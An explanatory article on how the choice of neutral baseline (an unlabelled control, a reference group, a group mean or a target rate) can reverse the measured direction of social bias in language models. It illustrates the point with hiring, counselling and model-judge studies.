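# How the Choice of Neutral Baseline Changes the Measured Direction of Model Bias

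## Why every measure of bias needs a baseline

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help people screen job applications, mark essays and give advice. Researchers test these models for social bias, a tendency to treat people differently because of their sex, race, class or other social group. The result is usually a positive or negative difference from a baseline. For example, a model might rate women 0.3 points higher than the baseline, or immigrants 0.2 points lower. The researcher has to choose the baseline, and a different choice can turn a bonus into a penalty even though the model's answers stay the same.

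### How a bias test works

A tester sends a model requests (prompts) that differ only in the words that signal a person's group, then compares the answers. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varies a sentence placed before the task, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) varies only the name, using 24,024 pairs of job candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White one. The design comes from experiments on human employers, in which researchers send out matched applications under different names and count the replies.

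In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) give a larger example. They wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording, but kept the same jobs, schooling and skills. Five models then estimated a salary for each version. When instructed to consider the entire profile, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average.

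Keita and colleagues list earlier hiring studies in which the size and even the direction of the gap differ between models, tasks and prompts. Much of that disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. But the studies also differ in the baseline they subtract, and that alone can give their results opposite signs.

The subtraction is easiest to see in an older test. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, studied programs that rate film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), built on an early language model called BERT and its relatives. They made two versions of each review, one with all the gendered words male and one with them all female. For review *i*, with *s* as the rating,

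bias(*i*) = *s*(*i*, male) − *s*(*i*, female)

and the bias of the whole program is the average of this over all reviews. A positive result means higher ratings for the male versions. Of 63 programs, 57 showed a highly significant bias: 41 towards male terms and 16 towards female ones. Reviews with opposite signs cancel in the average, so Jentzsch and Turan also reported the average absolute difference, which gives the size of the effect without its direction.

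The male version comes first in that formula only by convention. Reversing the subtraction flips every sign without changing the underlying fact. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that would shift power, has a similar convention. It counts the prompts that a model refuses only in the altered version (*b*) and those it refuses only in the reference version (*c*), then computes (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the result is 0.5. Swapping the names of the two versions makes it −0.5. This change of sign is harmless as long as the reader knows which version is which, but problems start when a third condition is available to subtract.

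### What counts as zero

Statisticians had worked this out long before anyone tested a chatbot. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote that the effect of a cause "is always relative to another cause". He defined the effect of a treatment *t* on a unit *u* (a patient, a pupil, a plot of land) as

*Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) − *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*)

where *Y*<sub>t</sub> is the unit's response under the treatment and *Y*<sub>c</sub> its response under some other condition *c*. A new drug can do better than a placebo and worse than the old drug. Asking for its effect without naming *c* has no answer.

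Nobody can observe both terms of Holland's formula for the same person. A child cannot go through the same school year twice under two arithmetic programmes. But testers of language models can run the same model on both versions of a prompt, starting fresh each time. The same prompt can still produce different answers, so testers average the results of repeated runs.

Holland also denied that race or gender could be a cause, because the same student could not have had a different race or gender. A bias test avoids this objection by changing the words in a text. Strictly, it therefore measures the effect of those words, and the choice of words matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) covers 14.8 million prompts that ask for advice and finds that different ways of signalling the same group give only partly overlapping results.

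Three terms follow from Holland's formula. The baseline, or reference condition, is the condition that counts as zero. The researcher subtracts its result from the result of interest or compares the two. A contrast is the difference between the results of two stated conditions. A sign reversal occurs when the same model and data show a positive effect against one baseline and a negative effect against another.

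Tests of model behaviour use three kinds of baseline. One is an unlabelled control, a prompt that mentions no group. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked models about "a student" and subtracted the average answer from the average for each of fourteen labelled groups.

Another baseline is a reference group, a named group that serves as zero for the others. White names are the reference when a study reports how much worse Black names do. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) defines the parity gap as the average difference in a model's preference for two such groups, so zero means equal treatment. Sociologists have used reference groups for decades and mostly pick the dominant one. *Reconsidering the Reference Category* (Johfre and Freese, 2021) reviewed several years of tables in two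 leading journals. White people were in the reference group in 92% of the tables with a race variable, and men were the reference in 76% of those with a gender variable. Only half of the race tables and about a fifth of the gender tables stated the reference, so readers often had to guess what zero meant. The baseline can also be the average over all groups. *C2PO* (2025) adds up how far each group's error rate is from the overall rate, in either direction.

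The remaining source of a baseline is a target rate, an outside standard such as an equal split or a share from labour statistics. It suits tests that produce a set of people rather than a score. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, had two image generators make 3,200 pictures from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's model produced mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men, so the two models have opposite biases when measured against an equal split.

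Methods that explain a model's output also subtract a baseline. Feature attribution takes the difference between a model's output on an input and its output on a baseline, then divides that difference among the input's features. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, measures the contribution of an applicant's protected features relative to a "privileged baseline". Ablation replaces the activity of an internal part of a model with a substitute value and uses the resulting output as the baseline.

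### One résumé, five baselines

Suppose a model scores a résumé 5.9 out of ten when no group is stated. The same résumé gets 6.3 when it states that the applicant belongs to group A, 6.6 for group B and 6.0 for group C. These numbers are invented but not unusual. Each row of the table subtracts a different baseline from the same three scores.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Group A (6.3) | Group B (6.6) | Group C (6.0) | B minus C |
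|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group stated | 5.9 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| Group A | 6.3 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 6.6 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Group C | 6.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Equal-weight mean of A, B and C | 6.3 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The model favours all three groups when the baseline is the unlabelled control, penalises C when the baseline is group A, and penalises both A and C when the baseline is group B. Someone who read only one row of the table would miss that the direction of the measured bias for A and C depends on the baseline.

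The rows for group A and for the mean hold the same figures, but A's zero has a different meaning in each. In the row for group A, A is compared with itself, so it would be at zero whatever its score. In the row for the mean, A is at zero because its score happens to equal the average of the groups that the tester included. If the tester left B out, the mean would fall to 6.15 and A would be at +0.15.

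The last column, B minus C, is 0.6 under every baseline because the baseline score *z* cancels out in (6.6 − *z*) − (6.0 − *z*). Johfre and Freese make the same point about regression tables, where a reader can get the contrast between any two groups by subtracting one coefficient from the other. The model therefore scores B 0.6 points above C whichever baseline is used, but whether it penalises C depends on the baseline. As the baseline rises from 5.9, C falls below it after 6.0, A after 6.3 and B after 6.6. A group's sign reverses when two baselines lie on opposite sides of its score, so groups in the middle of the range are the easiest to flip.

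A gap of 0.6 between B and C could be a bonus for B, a penalty for C or some of each. People often want to know which, so reporting only the gap is not enough. Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2012), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, complain that economists usually take the majority's outcome as the norm and call the gap discrimination, when the majority could just as easily be getting special treatment. The distinction matters because, in one economic model the paper discusses, wage gaps that come from favouritism can persist in a competitive market.

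To distinguish favouritism from discrimination, economists ran an experiment with 1,495 exams at Maastricht University. Students at some desks had instructions to write only an ID number, so graders saw names on an effectively random subset of the exams. For each group of students, the economists compared grades on named and unnamed exams. Graders gave a bonus to students of their own nationality when they could see names, but did not mark other students down. The economists found neither favouritism nor discrimination by gender. Comparing only the grades of different nationalities could not have shown whether graders favoured one or penalised the other.

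In a similar test, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) had the free versions of eight chatbots rate résumés from 1 to 100, under Black, Hispanic and White names of both sexes and with "Name Redacted" in place of a name. On an underqualified applicant's résumé, the fast version of Google's Gemini scored all six groups below the redacted copy, from 8.3 points lower for White women to 23.8 points lower for Hispanic women. On another résumé, the fast version of Anthropic's Claude scored all six groups 3.5 to 4.4 points above the redacted copy.

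The same Gemini scores can be measured with White men as the baseline. White men scored 21.4 points below the redacted copy, so White women move from −8.3 to +13.1, Hispanic men from −17.1 to +4.3, Black men from −18.8 to +2.6 and Black women from −20.8 to +0.6. Only Hispanic women stay negative, at −2.4. Gemini, which penalised every group relative to the redacted copy, now favours four of the other five groups over White men. The smaller differences may be noise. Webster tested each group against the redacted copy, and Johfre and Freese warn that a table of differences from one baseline usually lacks the standard errors for any other.

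### Two meanings of "neutral"

Researchers often call the unlabelled control neutral, which can mean either that the prompt carries no information about the person's group or that the result is fair. The design guarantees only the first. In the invented example, the résumé scores 5.9 without group information, but the test doesn't show that it deserves 5.9. It may deserve 6.3, in which case group A gets the right score and the anonymous applicant gets a score that is 0.4 too low.

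There is good evidence that models' answers can lean towards particular groups even when the prompt contains no group information. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 models rate how polite, intimate or offensive various texts were, and compared the distribution of their ratings with those of human raters from different groups. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models' ratings were most similar to those of White, college-educated raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to White raters exceeded similarity to Black raters by an average of 0.089 for models without instruction training (the stage that teaches a model to follow requests) and 0.047 for models with it. The average gap between men and women was under 0.01, so the same prompt gave a nearly even result for gender but not for race. Balestri's image prompts also contained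 no group information, and more than 96% of the people in the resulting pictures were white.

A baseline can also be fair by someone's standard and still contain information. An equal split between men and women is a claim about how the output ought to look, not a description of what a model produces when nobody mentions gender. The equal-weight mean in the table treats the three groups alike, but every score in it comes from a prompt with a label.

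Removing only the group information is difficult, because deleting a label can change other things. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models had to choose between two versions of a résumé. They picked the group-neutral version 64.8% of the time and the versions with ethnic or cultural markers 58.8% to 63.4% of the time. The paper attributes this gap, which could look like a penalty for ethnicity, to a preference for more complete content. If so, the neutral version is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the markers.

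A contrast of zero does not prove fairness either. In Webster's test, the fast version of xAI's Grok showed a difference of 0.0 for all six groups on two of the three résumés. When Webster then had it rate applicants for a job as a human-resources manager, it gave 92 to the candidate with the right background, 92 to a candidate from bank call centres and 89 to a finance manager.

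## When no group is mentioned: the unlabelled control

Subtracting the score of an unlabelled control, such as "a student", from a group's score shows how the model's answer changes when the prompt names that group. Part of the change may come from adding any label at all and part from the particular label, and simple algebra separates the two.

### Splitting the contrast

Let *s*<sub>g</sub> be the average score of group *g* and *c* the score of the unlabelled control. Let *m* be the grand mean, the average over all the groups in the test, here with equal weights. Adding and subtracting *m* gives

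*s*<sub>g</sub> − *c* = (*m* − *c*) + (*s*<sub>g</sub> − *m*)

The first bracket does not contain *g*, so it is the same for every group. It is the labelling effect, the average change in score when a tester adds a group label to an unlabelled prompt. The second bracket is the group's distance from the grand mean, and only this part differs between groups. The distances add up to zero, so a reader can calculate the labelling effect by averaging all the contrasts with the control.

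In the invented résumé example, the control scores 5.9 and the grand mean is 6.3, so the labelling effect is +0.4. The groups' distances from the grand mean are 0 for A, +0.3 for B and −0.3 for C. Group C still scores 0.1 above the control because the +0.4 labelling effect outweighs its −0.3. If the labelling effect is large enough, every group's difference from the control has the same sign, however unequally the model treats the groups.

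Rewording the control changes *c* and therefore only the labelling effect, but changing the list of groups changes both parts. Without group B, the grand mean falls to 6.15, the labelling effect becomes +0.25 and C's distance from the grand mean becomes −0.15, although C's contrast with the control is still +0.1.

Random error in the control also shifts every group's result. If the control scores 0.1 too low by chance, every group's difference from it rises by 0.1. A table of positive differences can then look like many separate findings, even though they all depend on the same control measurement.

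### 243,000 answers about students

The educational counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues contains examples of both parts. The researchers wrote short descriptions of school students for ten kinds of decision, including college counselling, graduation planning and selection for gifted programmes. Each description came at nine levels of detail, from the student's identity alone to grades and attendance figures. The researchers used ten versions of each description and asked three questions about every student.

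Each prompt described the student either as "a student" or with one of fourteen identities: eight combinations of race and gender, four economic levels from low-income to affluent, and two immigration-related backgrounds. Six models, two each from OpenAI and DeepSeek and one each from Google and xAI, answered 40,500 prompts each, for a total of 243,000 responses. The researchers instructed the models to act as an experienced school counsellor and reply with a single letter, which was converted to a score from 1 to 4. On the question about a student's future, for example, 1 meant the service industry and 4 a professional career.

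Economic labels had the most consistent effects. In graduation planning, when the prompt gave only the student's identity, low-income students scored 0.59 below the control and affluent students 0.39 above it, a gap of almost one point on a four-point scale. College counselling gave a similar result, with low-income students 0.42 below the control and affluent students 0.47 above it.

Race labels had a different effect when the description was vague and negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", with nearly every group scoring above the control. In graduation planning, Asian female students scored 0.62 above the control and African American female students 0.50. In gifted identification, African American male students scored 0.56 above it and Asian female students 0.52. The groups in each pair are only 0.12 and 0.04 apart, so most of the difference from the control comes from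 adding any label, rather than from the group it names. These contrasts were among the largest in the study, but for Google's Gemini Flash even the average across groups was +0.52.

Adamczyk and colleagues mainly conclude that the contrasts are smaller when prompts give more detail. The average contrast, ignoring sign, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete metrics. For economic labels, it fell from 0.31 when the prompt gave only an identity to 0.08 when it added average grades and attendance. They suggest that models fill gaps in the information with associations about the group. This is plausible, especially for the economic labels, where the contrasts have opposite signs.

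However, an average of absolute values doesn't separate the two parts of a contrast. If all fourteen contrasts were +0.19, their mean size would be 0.19 with no inequality between the groups. If seven were +0.19 and seven were −0.19, the mean size would be the same, but the labelling effect would be zero. The fall from 0.19 to 0.07 could therefore reflect a smaller gap between groups, a smaller difference between labelled and unlabelled students, or both.

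The results also varied widely between models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, only working-class students differed significantly from the control. DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students 0.29 above the control on average when the description included ordinary grades, and it favoured every labelled group, including White students, over "a student". Across all 756 combinations of group, detail and decision in the main analysis, 111 (14.7%) were statistically significant. These tests are not independent, because each set of fourteen contrasts subtracts the same control average, which is based on 180 answers.

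The direction of the measured bias sometimes changed even when the baseline stayed the same. The models were asked whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or outside causes. When the prompt gave a vague positive description of the student, they were harsher on immigrant students than on the control (−0.25), but when it gave average grades and attendance, they were more sympathetic to immigrant students (+0.30).

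### A bonus for the groups or a low score for the control?

Adamczyk and colleagues describe the result for vague negative descriptions as compensation for a harsh report, and suggest that training may have overcorrected for bias. But the models may instead judge an anonymous student with a bad report unusually harshly, and any personal detail may soften the judgment. The numbers fit both explanations equally well, because the labelling effect is *m* − *c*, which grows in the same way whether *m* rises or *c* falls, so choosing between them takes more evidence.

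A placebo label, a detail that ought to be irrelevant, can help test whether a model is responding to the group mentioned. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had GPT-4o and Claude rate how offensive or polite texts were on a five-point scale. Some prompts gave the model a demographic profile to adopt, while others gave it a height, star sign, house number and favourite colour. Demographic profiles changed the ratings by an average of 0.16 to 0.25 points, ignoring direction. The placebo profiles also caused substantial changes, some larger than the demographic ones, although no particular star sign or house number had a notable effect. A large change from the control is therefore weak evidence that the model is responding to the group.

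In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) used placebos to study trust. Models had to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from, partly from another participant's report, and say how reliable that participant was. An answer of 50% amounted to discarding the report as worthless. The participant had no description, a placebo description such as "left-handed", or a description that mentioned a group. Any description made models discard the report more often, so part of the effect of mentioning a group has nothing to do with race.

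Race still mattered far more. Models discarded the report in 13% of sessions when the participant had no description, 17% for a white elementary-school boy and 77% for a Black one. The grand mean of the two boys is 47%, which gives a labelling effect of 34 percentage points. Most of that effect comes from the Black boy, whose rate is 64 points above the control, while the white boy's is only 4 points above. Because the labelling effect is an average, one extreme group can produce nearly all of it, so it needs to be read next to the individual contrasts.

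An outside standard, where one exists, can also show whether the unlabelled control is too high or too low. In the study of model judges by Occhipinti and colleagues, politeness ratings without a profile averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human raters averaged 0.58, so the unlabelled control was too low. Adding a racial profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings in every case, by 0.051 for White, 0.029 for Asian and 0.003 for Black. Real Asian raters scored politeness slightly below the human average, so the Asian profile moved the models' ratings in the wrong direction for that group but still brought them closer to human ratings.

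The same kind of shift away from the control that corrected the model in the other task introduced error on offensiveness. Profiles that raised a model's offensiveness ratings reduced its agreement with the people it was supposed to imitate, with a correlation of −0.93 between the change in rating and the change in agreement.

The counselling study has no such standard, since nobody knows what score an invented student deserves. It also didn't include a placebo such as "a left-handed student". The safest description of its result is that, when the reports were vague and negative, the models scored nearly every labelled group above "a student", which leaves open whether they favoured those groups.

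Shared shifts appear in other tests. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compares emotional responses to headlines with and without a demographic persona. Responses without a persona usually started out more negative than those with one. Responses with Black personas were also more negative than those with White personas on most measures. The measured direction for Black personas would therefore often reverse, from positive against the unlabelled control to negative against White personas.

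### Whom a model assumes by default

When a prompt mentions no group, the model still defaults to a particular kind of person. The models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested leaned towards White, college-educated raters, and their default age depended on training. Models without instruction training were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most models with it were closest to the youngest, so the "neutral" baseline can differ in age between two versions of the same model.

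Schäfer and colleagues earlier found a similar racial pattern in GPT-4o and Claude. The models' offensiveness ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black raters' than from White raters', a small gap on a five-point scale. The researchers found no significant difference by gender.

Schäfer and colleagues then looked for the default by adding profiles and checking which ones changed the ratings least. On this measure, the racial pattern mostly disappeared. On offensiveness, a Black profile moved Claude's ratings by 0.15 points and a White one by 0.16; for GPT-4o, the figures were 0.22 and 0.18. A model can agree more with White raters and still react about equally to either label. The researchers concluded that neither model had one clear default persona.

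It also matters whose identity is missing. These two studies concern the point of view from which the model judges a text, while a hiring or counselling test concerns the person being judged. A model that rates emails as a White graduate would does not necessarily treat "a student" as a White graduate.

There is some evidence about that imagined person. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) uses a language model to study gendered words in two collections of fiction. The model treated "person" and "people" as neutral in 52.4% and 57.4% of cases, with a strong lean towards the masculine. Balestri cites similar results in humans, who tend to think of men when they read generic masculine words, even when told to read them as generic. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), most models gave answers suited to adults when the prompt said nothing about the user. None of this shows which kind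 of student the six counselling models defaulted to, but it makes it unlikely that they had no default.

### What anonymised résumés still give away

In hiring tests, the control is often a résumé without a name, but other details may still reveal the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. Models could then identify ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with scores of at least 0.911. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and wrong identifications.

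The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so a candidate's group may be harder to infer from real résumés. Still, one line can be enough to reveal it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 for ethnicity with all the details present and 0.130 with none, and nearly all of the difference came from the list of languages. Thirty-two human volunteers also identified ethnicity perfectly or almost perfectly once they had seen all the details.

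For their control, Tan and colleagues deleted the whole section that held these details, reasoning that almost any language or hobby would carry some association with a group. This avoids those associations, but it also leaves the control résumé with less content than the versions it is compared with. Eighteen models then compared each version with the control. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so 0.5 means no preference. The table breaks down the average win rates for 50 jobs in occupations with a roughly even balance of men and women.

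| Details associated with | Win rate against control | Contrast with 0.5 | Labelling effect | Distance from grand mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese applicants | 0.648 | +0.148 | +0.107 | +0.041 |
| Caucasian applicants | 0.608 | +0.108 | +0.107 | +0.001 |
| Malay applicants | 0.593 | +0.093 | +0.107 | −0.014 |
| Indian applicants | 0.580 | +0.080 | +0.107 | −0.027 |

Every group beats the control, even the Indian applicants, who come last among the groups. A company that checked only the third column might conclude that the model favours minorities. The last column shows a modest advantage for Chinese applicants over the rest.

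The extra content probably explains much of the shared +0.107. In a follow-up with four smaller models, the résumés differed from the control only in a line listing the applicant's languages. Speaking a second language is a skill, even when the job doesn't require it, so a model could prefer all four versions to the control without favouring any ethnicity. With GPT-5 mini, the Chinese version had a win rate of 0.890, and the lowest group had a win rate of about 0.757. Mistral's model showed almost no preference, with an average close to 0.5 for every group.

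### Why the control is still worth having

Despite these problems, only a third condition can split a gap between two groups into favour and penalty. In the exam experiment by Feld and colleagues, students in the first three rows of each block were told to leave off their names. The university had already assigned seats by ID number, so students could not choose whether they received this instruction. About a fifth of the students in those rows wrote their names anyway, so the economists compared students by the instructions they received. The sample covered 25 courses and 42 graders.

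The economists calculated two contrasts, one for students who shared the grader's nationality and one for those who did not:

favouritism = (own nationality, named) − (own nationality, nameless)

discrimination = (other nationality, nameless) − (other nationality, named)

Any difference between how German and Dutch students write cancels out within each formula. Favouritism was 0.165 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. Discrimination was −0.028, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Favouritism was statistically significant only when the grader had not taught the student, at 0.280 standard deviations compared with 0.060 otherwise.

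All of this assumes that graders treated nameless exams neutrally, and Feld and colleagues tested that assumption more carefully than most studies of language models do. Graders might have resented students who left off their names, which would lower the control scores and make graders appear to favour everyone else. Four of the 33 graders who answered a survey said they had been annoyed. Excluding the annoyed graders raised the estimate of favouritism to 0.255.

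A more serious possibility is that graders guessed. Suppose a grader gives a bonus *e* to students of the same nationality and a penalty *x* to others, and knows that a share *w* of the class has the grader's nationality. Faced with a nameless exam, the grader might apply the average treatment, *we* − (1 − *w*)*x*. The two contrasts then become

measured favouritism = (1 − *w*)(*e* + *x*)

measured discrimination = *w*(*e* + *x*)

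If *w* is 0.4 and the grader only gives a bonus of 0.2, the experiment will show favouritism of 0.12 and discrimination of 0.08, although the grader penalises no one. The total of 0.2 is correct, but how it splits between favouritism and discrimination depends entirely on the mix of students the grader assumes.

The Maastricht grades did not fit this pattern well. Guessing should have produced some measured discrimination, and there was none. A formal test rejected the hypothesis that all graders were guessing for gender (*p* = 0.027) and came close to rejecting it for nationality (*p* = 0.053). Feld and colleagues call this very strong evidence, which seems overstated for nationality. They also calculated that the favouritism would remain statistically significant until more than half of the graders were guessing.

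The same check works for language models. If a model treats an unlabelled person as a mixture of the groups in the test, the control must score between the lowest group and the highest. In the invented résumé example it scores below all three, so a mixture of A, B and C can't explain it. A mixture also can't explain Webster's test of Gemini, where the résumé with a redacted name scored above all six groups, or the cases in the counselling study where every group did better than "a student". Something else must be affecting those scores, such as the amount of detail or the mere presence of a description.

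The economic labels in graduation planning are different because the control lies between the two labelled groups. If the models took "a student" to be affluent with 60% probability and low-income with 40%, they would produce almost exactly the study's contrasts of +0.39 and −0.59. With even odds, the same models would have shown +0.49 and −0.49. The gap between the groups would still be 0.98, but the apparent penalty for low-income students would shrink by 0.10 because of an assumption that isn't visible in the prompt.

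A recent study of model judges, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. Ten models scored sets of story ideas from 1 to 7, first without labels and then with a sometimes false label attributing each set either to the judge itself or to "another language model". Sets labelled as the judge's own work averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. The unlabelled scores fell between the two, so Chae and colleagues concluded that judges both raise the scores of their own work and lower those of others. But the unlabelled scores would also fall there if judges silently guessed the source of each unlabelled set, even if they only raised their own scores or only lowered those of others.

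## When another group is the baseline: separate scores and forced choices

Comparing two named groups directly avoids having to interpret an unlabelled prompt. Both people have a label, so the labelling effect cancels out, but the result no longer distinguishes a bonus for one group from a penalty for the other.

A tester can make this comparison by asking about each person separately ("Should the school hire Mary?" and then "Should the school hire James?") and subtracting one result from the other. Or the tester can show the model both people and make it choose. The same model can look almost even-handed in the first test and heavily biased in the second.

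### Measuring both designs on one scale

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues asked models the same questions in both forms and measured the results with the parity gap:

PG = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [*P*<sup>+</sup>(*i*) − *P*<sup>−</sup>(*i*)]

Here *N* is the number of test items, and *P*<sup>+</sup>(*i*) and *P*<sup>−</sup>(*i*) are the model's preferences for the options that the researchers label plus and minus in item *i*. The gap runs from −1 to 1, and zero means equal preference.

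In a forced choice, *P*<sup>+</sup> is the share of answers that pick the plus option. The researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels any habit of picking option A. The shares for the plus and minus options add up to 1, so a gap of 0.6 means the model picked the plus option 80% of the time.

For separate questions, the researchers find the share of "yes" answers for each option, *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub>, and divide each by their sum. The gap for one item is then

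(*p*<sub>+</sub> − *p*<sub>−</sub>)/(*p*<sub>+</sub> + *p*<sub>−</sub>)

or zero if the model never says yes to either. This is not a plain subtraction. If a model says yes 10% of the time for one person and 5% for the other, the gap is 0.33. If it says yes 90% and 85% of the time, the gap is 0.03, although the difference is five percentage points in both cases.

### The same models, asked two ways

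The main study covers ten models that anyone can download, with 14 to 120 billion parameters. Marcuzzi and colleagues collected 25 answers to every prompt and, by default, told the models to reason step by step before answering. They took questions from five existing bias benchmarks and rewrote them where necessary to fit both designs. Nothing in the questions pointed to a correct answer. The table gives the smallest and largest gender gaps among the ten models, ignoring sign for the separate questions.

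| Benchmark | Forced-choice question | Meaning of a positive gap | Gap, separate questions | Gap, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Which sentence is odder? | The model finds the unstereotypical sentence odder | 0.23 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.65 |
| RedditBias | Which sentence is odder? | The same | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.51 to 0.82 |
| BBQ | For example, who was the secretary? | The model gives the stereotyped answer | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
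| DiscrimEvalGen | For example, who should get the kidney? | The model favours the woman | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.77 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who wrote this toxic text? | The model blames the man | 0.14 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.99 |

With separate questions, most gaps were within about 0.1 of zero, except on StereoSet and DecodingTrust-Toxicity. Forced choices usually produced much larger gaps. On DiscrimEvalGen, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.01 when asked about men and women separately, but it picked the woman about 89% of the time when it had to choose between them.

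Switching between separate questions and a forced choice can change the direction of the measured bias as well as its size. On DecodingTrust-Toxicity, models more readily attributed toxic text to a Muslim than to a Christian when asked about each separately. When they had to choose between the two, eight of the ten models chose the Christian more often. Both tests used the same groups and texts, so the reference group cannot explain the reversal.

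When the same benchmark compared Black and White people, however, eight of the ten models had a larger gap with separate questions than in the forced choice. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, the gap was 0.86 with separate questions and 0.09 in the forced choice.

### Why forced choices usually give larger gaps

Part of the difference comes from ties. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer yes or no for each candidate separately. In 94% of the 24,024 pairs, the Black and White candidates got the same answer. In the other 1,396, the model advanced only the White candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times.

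The White advantage is 2.1 percentage points over all pairs, but White candidates win 68% of the pairs with different answers. A forced choice allows no ties, so the result would depend on how the model chose between candidates who had received the same answer. White candidates would win 51% of all pairs if the model chose at random in those cases, and 68% if it chose them as often as they win the other pairs.

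Marcuzzi and colleagues go further and argue that forced choices bring out prejudices that stay hidden when a model considers one person at a time. Their evidence is that most models kept their preferences even when told to answer at random. Llama 3.1 70B's gap on DiscrimEvalGen, for example, fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

For some models, though, the gap on StereoSet nearly disappeared when they were allowed to treat the options as equal. It fell from 0.65 to 0.03 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 0.58 to −0.02 for Qwen3.5 27B. For these models, a forced choice seems to measure what they do when they have to give a reason, which is not quite the same as a fixed prejudice.

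Removing the instruction to reason step by step also shrank many of the gaps. For a DeepSeek version of Llama 70B, the RedditBias gap fell from 0.82 to 0.05. A forced-choice result therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The two designs mostly agree when the text contains the answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this with questions about whom a pronoun refers to, BBQ questions with extra clues, and a general knowledge test. Differences between the designs were rarely statistically significant, and the BBQ gap never exceeded 0.05 in either design. The choice of design has the most influence when the model has no good reason to prefer either option, as in hiring audits that compare two résumés differing only in the name.

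### The sign depends on the key

The study's plus label stands for women, Black people and Muslims on DiscrimEvalGen, but for men, White people and Christians on DecodingTrust-Toxicity. The paper's general definition of plus as the stereotypical or historically advantaged side doesn't fit DiscrimEvalGen.

Llama 3.1 70B's forced-choice gender gaps on these two benchmarks are +0.77 and +0.95. If choosing the man counted as positive on both, they would be −0.77 and +0.95. The model gives the benefit to the woman in one test and the blame to the man in the other, so both results could count as leniency towards women, even when their signs differ. Averaging the signs across benchmarks makes sense only after deciding what a positive number means.

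### What a neutral answer hides

One remedy for a forced choice is to let the model decline to answer. Some studies treat frequent neutral answers as a sign of fairness. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested this by adding "Prefer not to answer" to the forced choices and "Skip" to the separate questions.

In forced choices, the models often took the neutral option. On BBQ, the ten main models declined between 80.5% and 99.7% of the time. But their remaining answers could be as lopsided as they were without the option. A DeepSeek version of Qwen 32B declined 88% of the DiscrimEvalGen choices, and its gap was 0.31 with or without the option. On DecodingTrust-Toxicity, gpt-oss-120b declined almost half the time, yet its gap rose from 0.85 to nearly 1.

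Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 decisions, picks the woman in eight and picks the man in two. When it does choose, it picks the woman four times as often as the man, which the 90% neutral rate can hide. The parity gap is 0.6 among the ten decisions where it chooses, but only six percentage points over all 100. Which figure is better depends on what happens to the other 90 decisions. If a person reviews them fairly, the overall harm may be small.

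The parity gap records equal preference when every answer to an item is neutral, so a model that often declines can lower its average gap without becoming fairer in the cases it decides. Marcuzzi and colleagues call the effect of the neutral option marginal. That fits the StereoSet results, but on BBQ the gap fell by more than 0.05 for nine of the ten models. Some of that fall may come from items that count as zero because every answer was neutral.

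### Which person is the reference?

Audits of high-stakes decisions often use a member of a dominant group as the reference. In an early example, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from job offers to organ transplants. "Yes" was always good for the person concerned. They varied age, gender and race to make 9,450 questions, each about one person.

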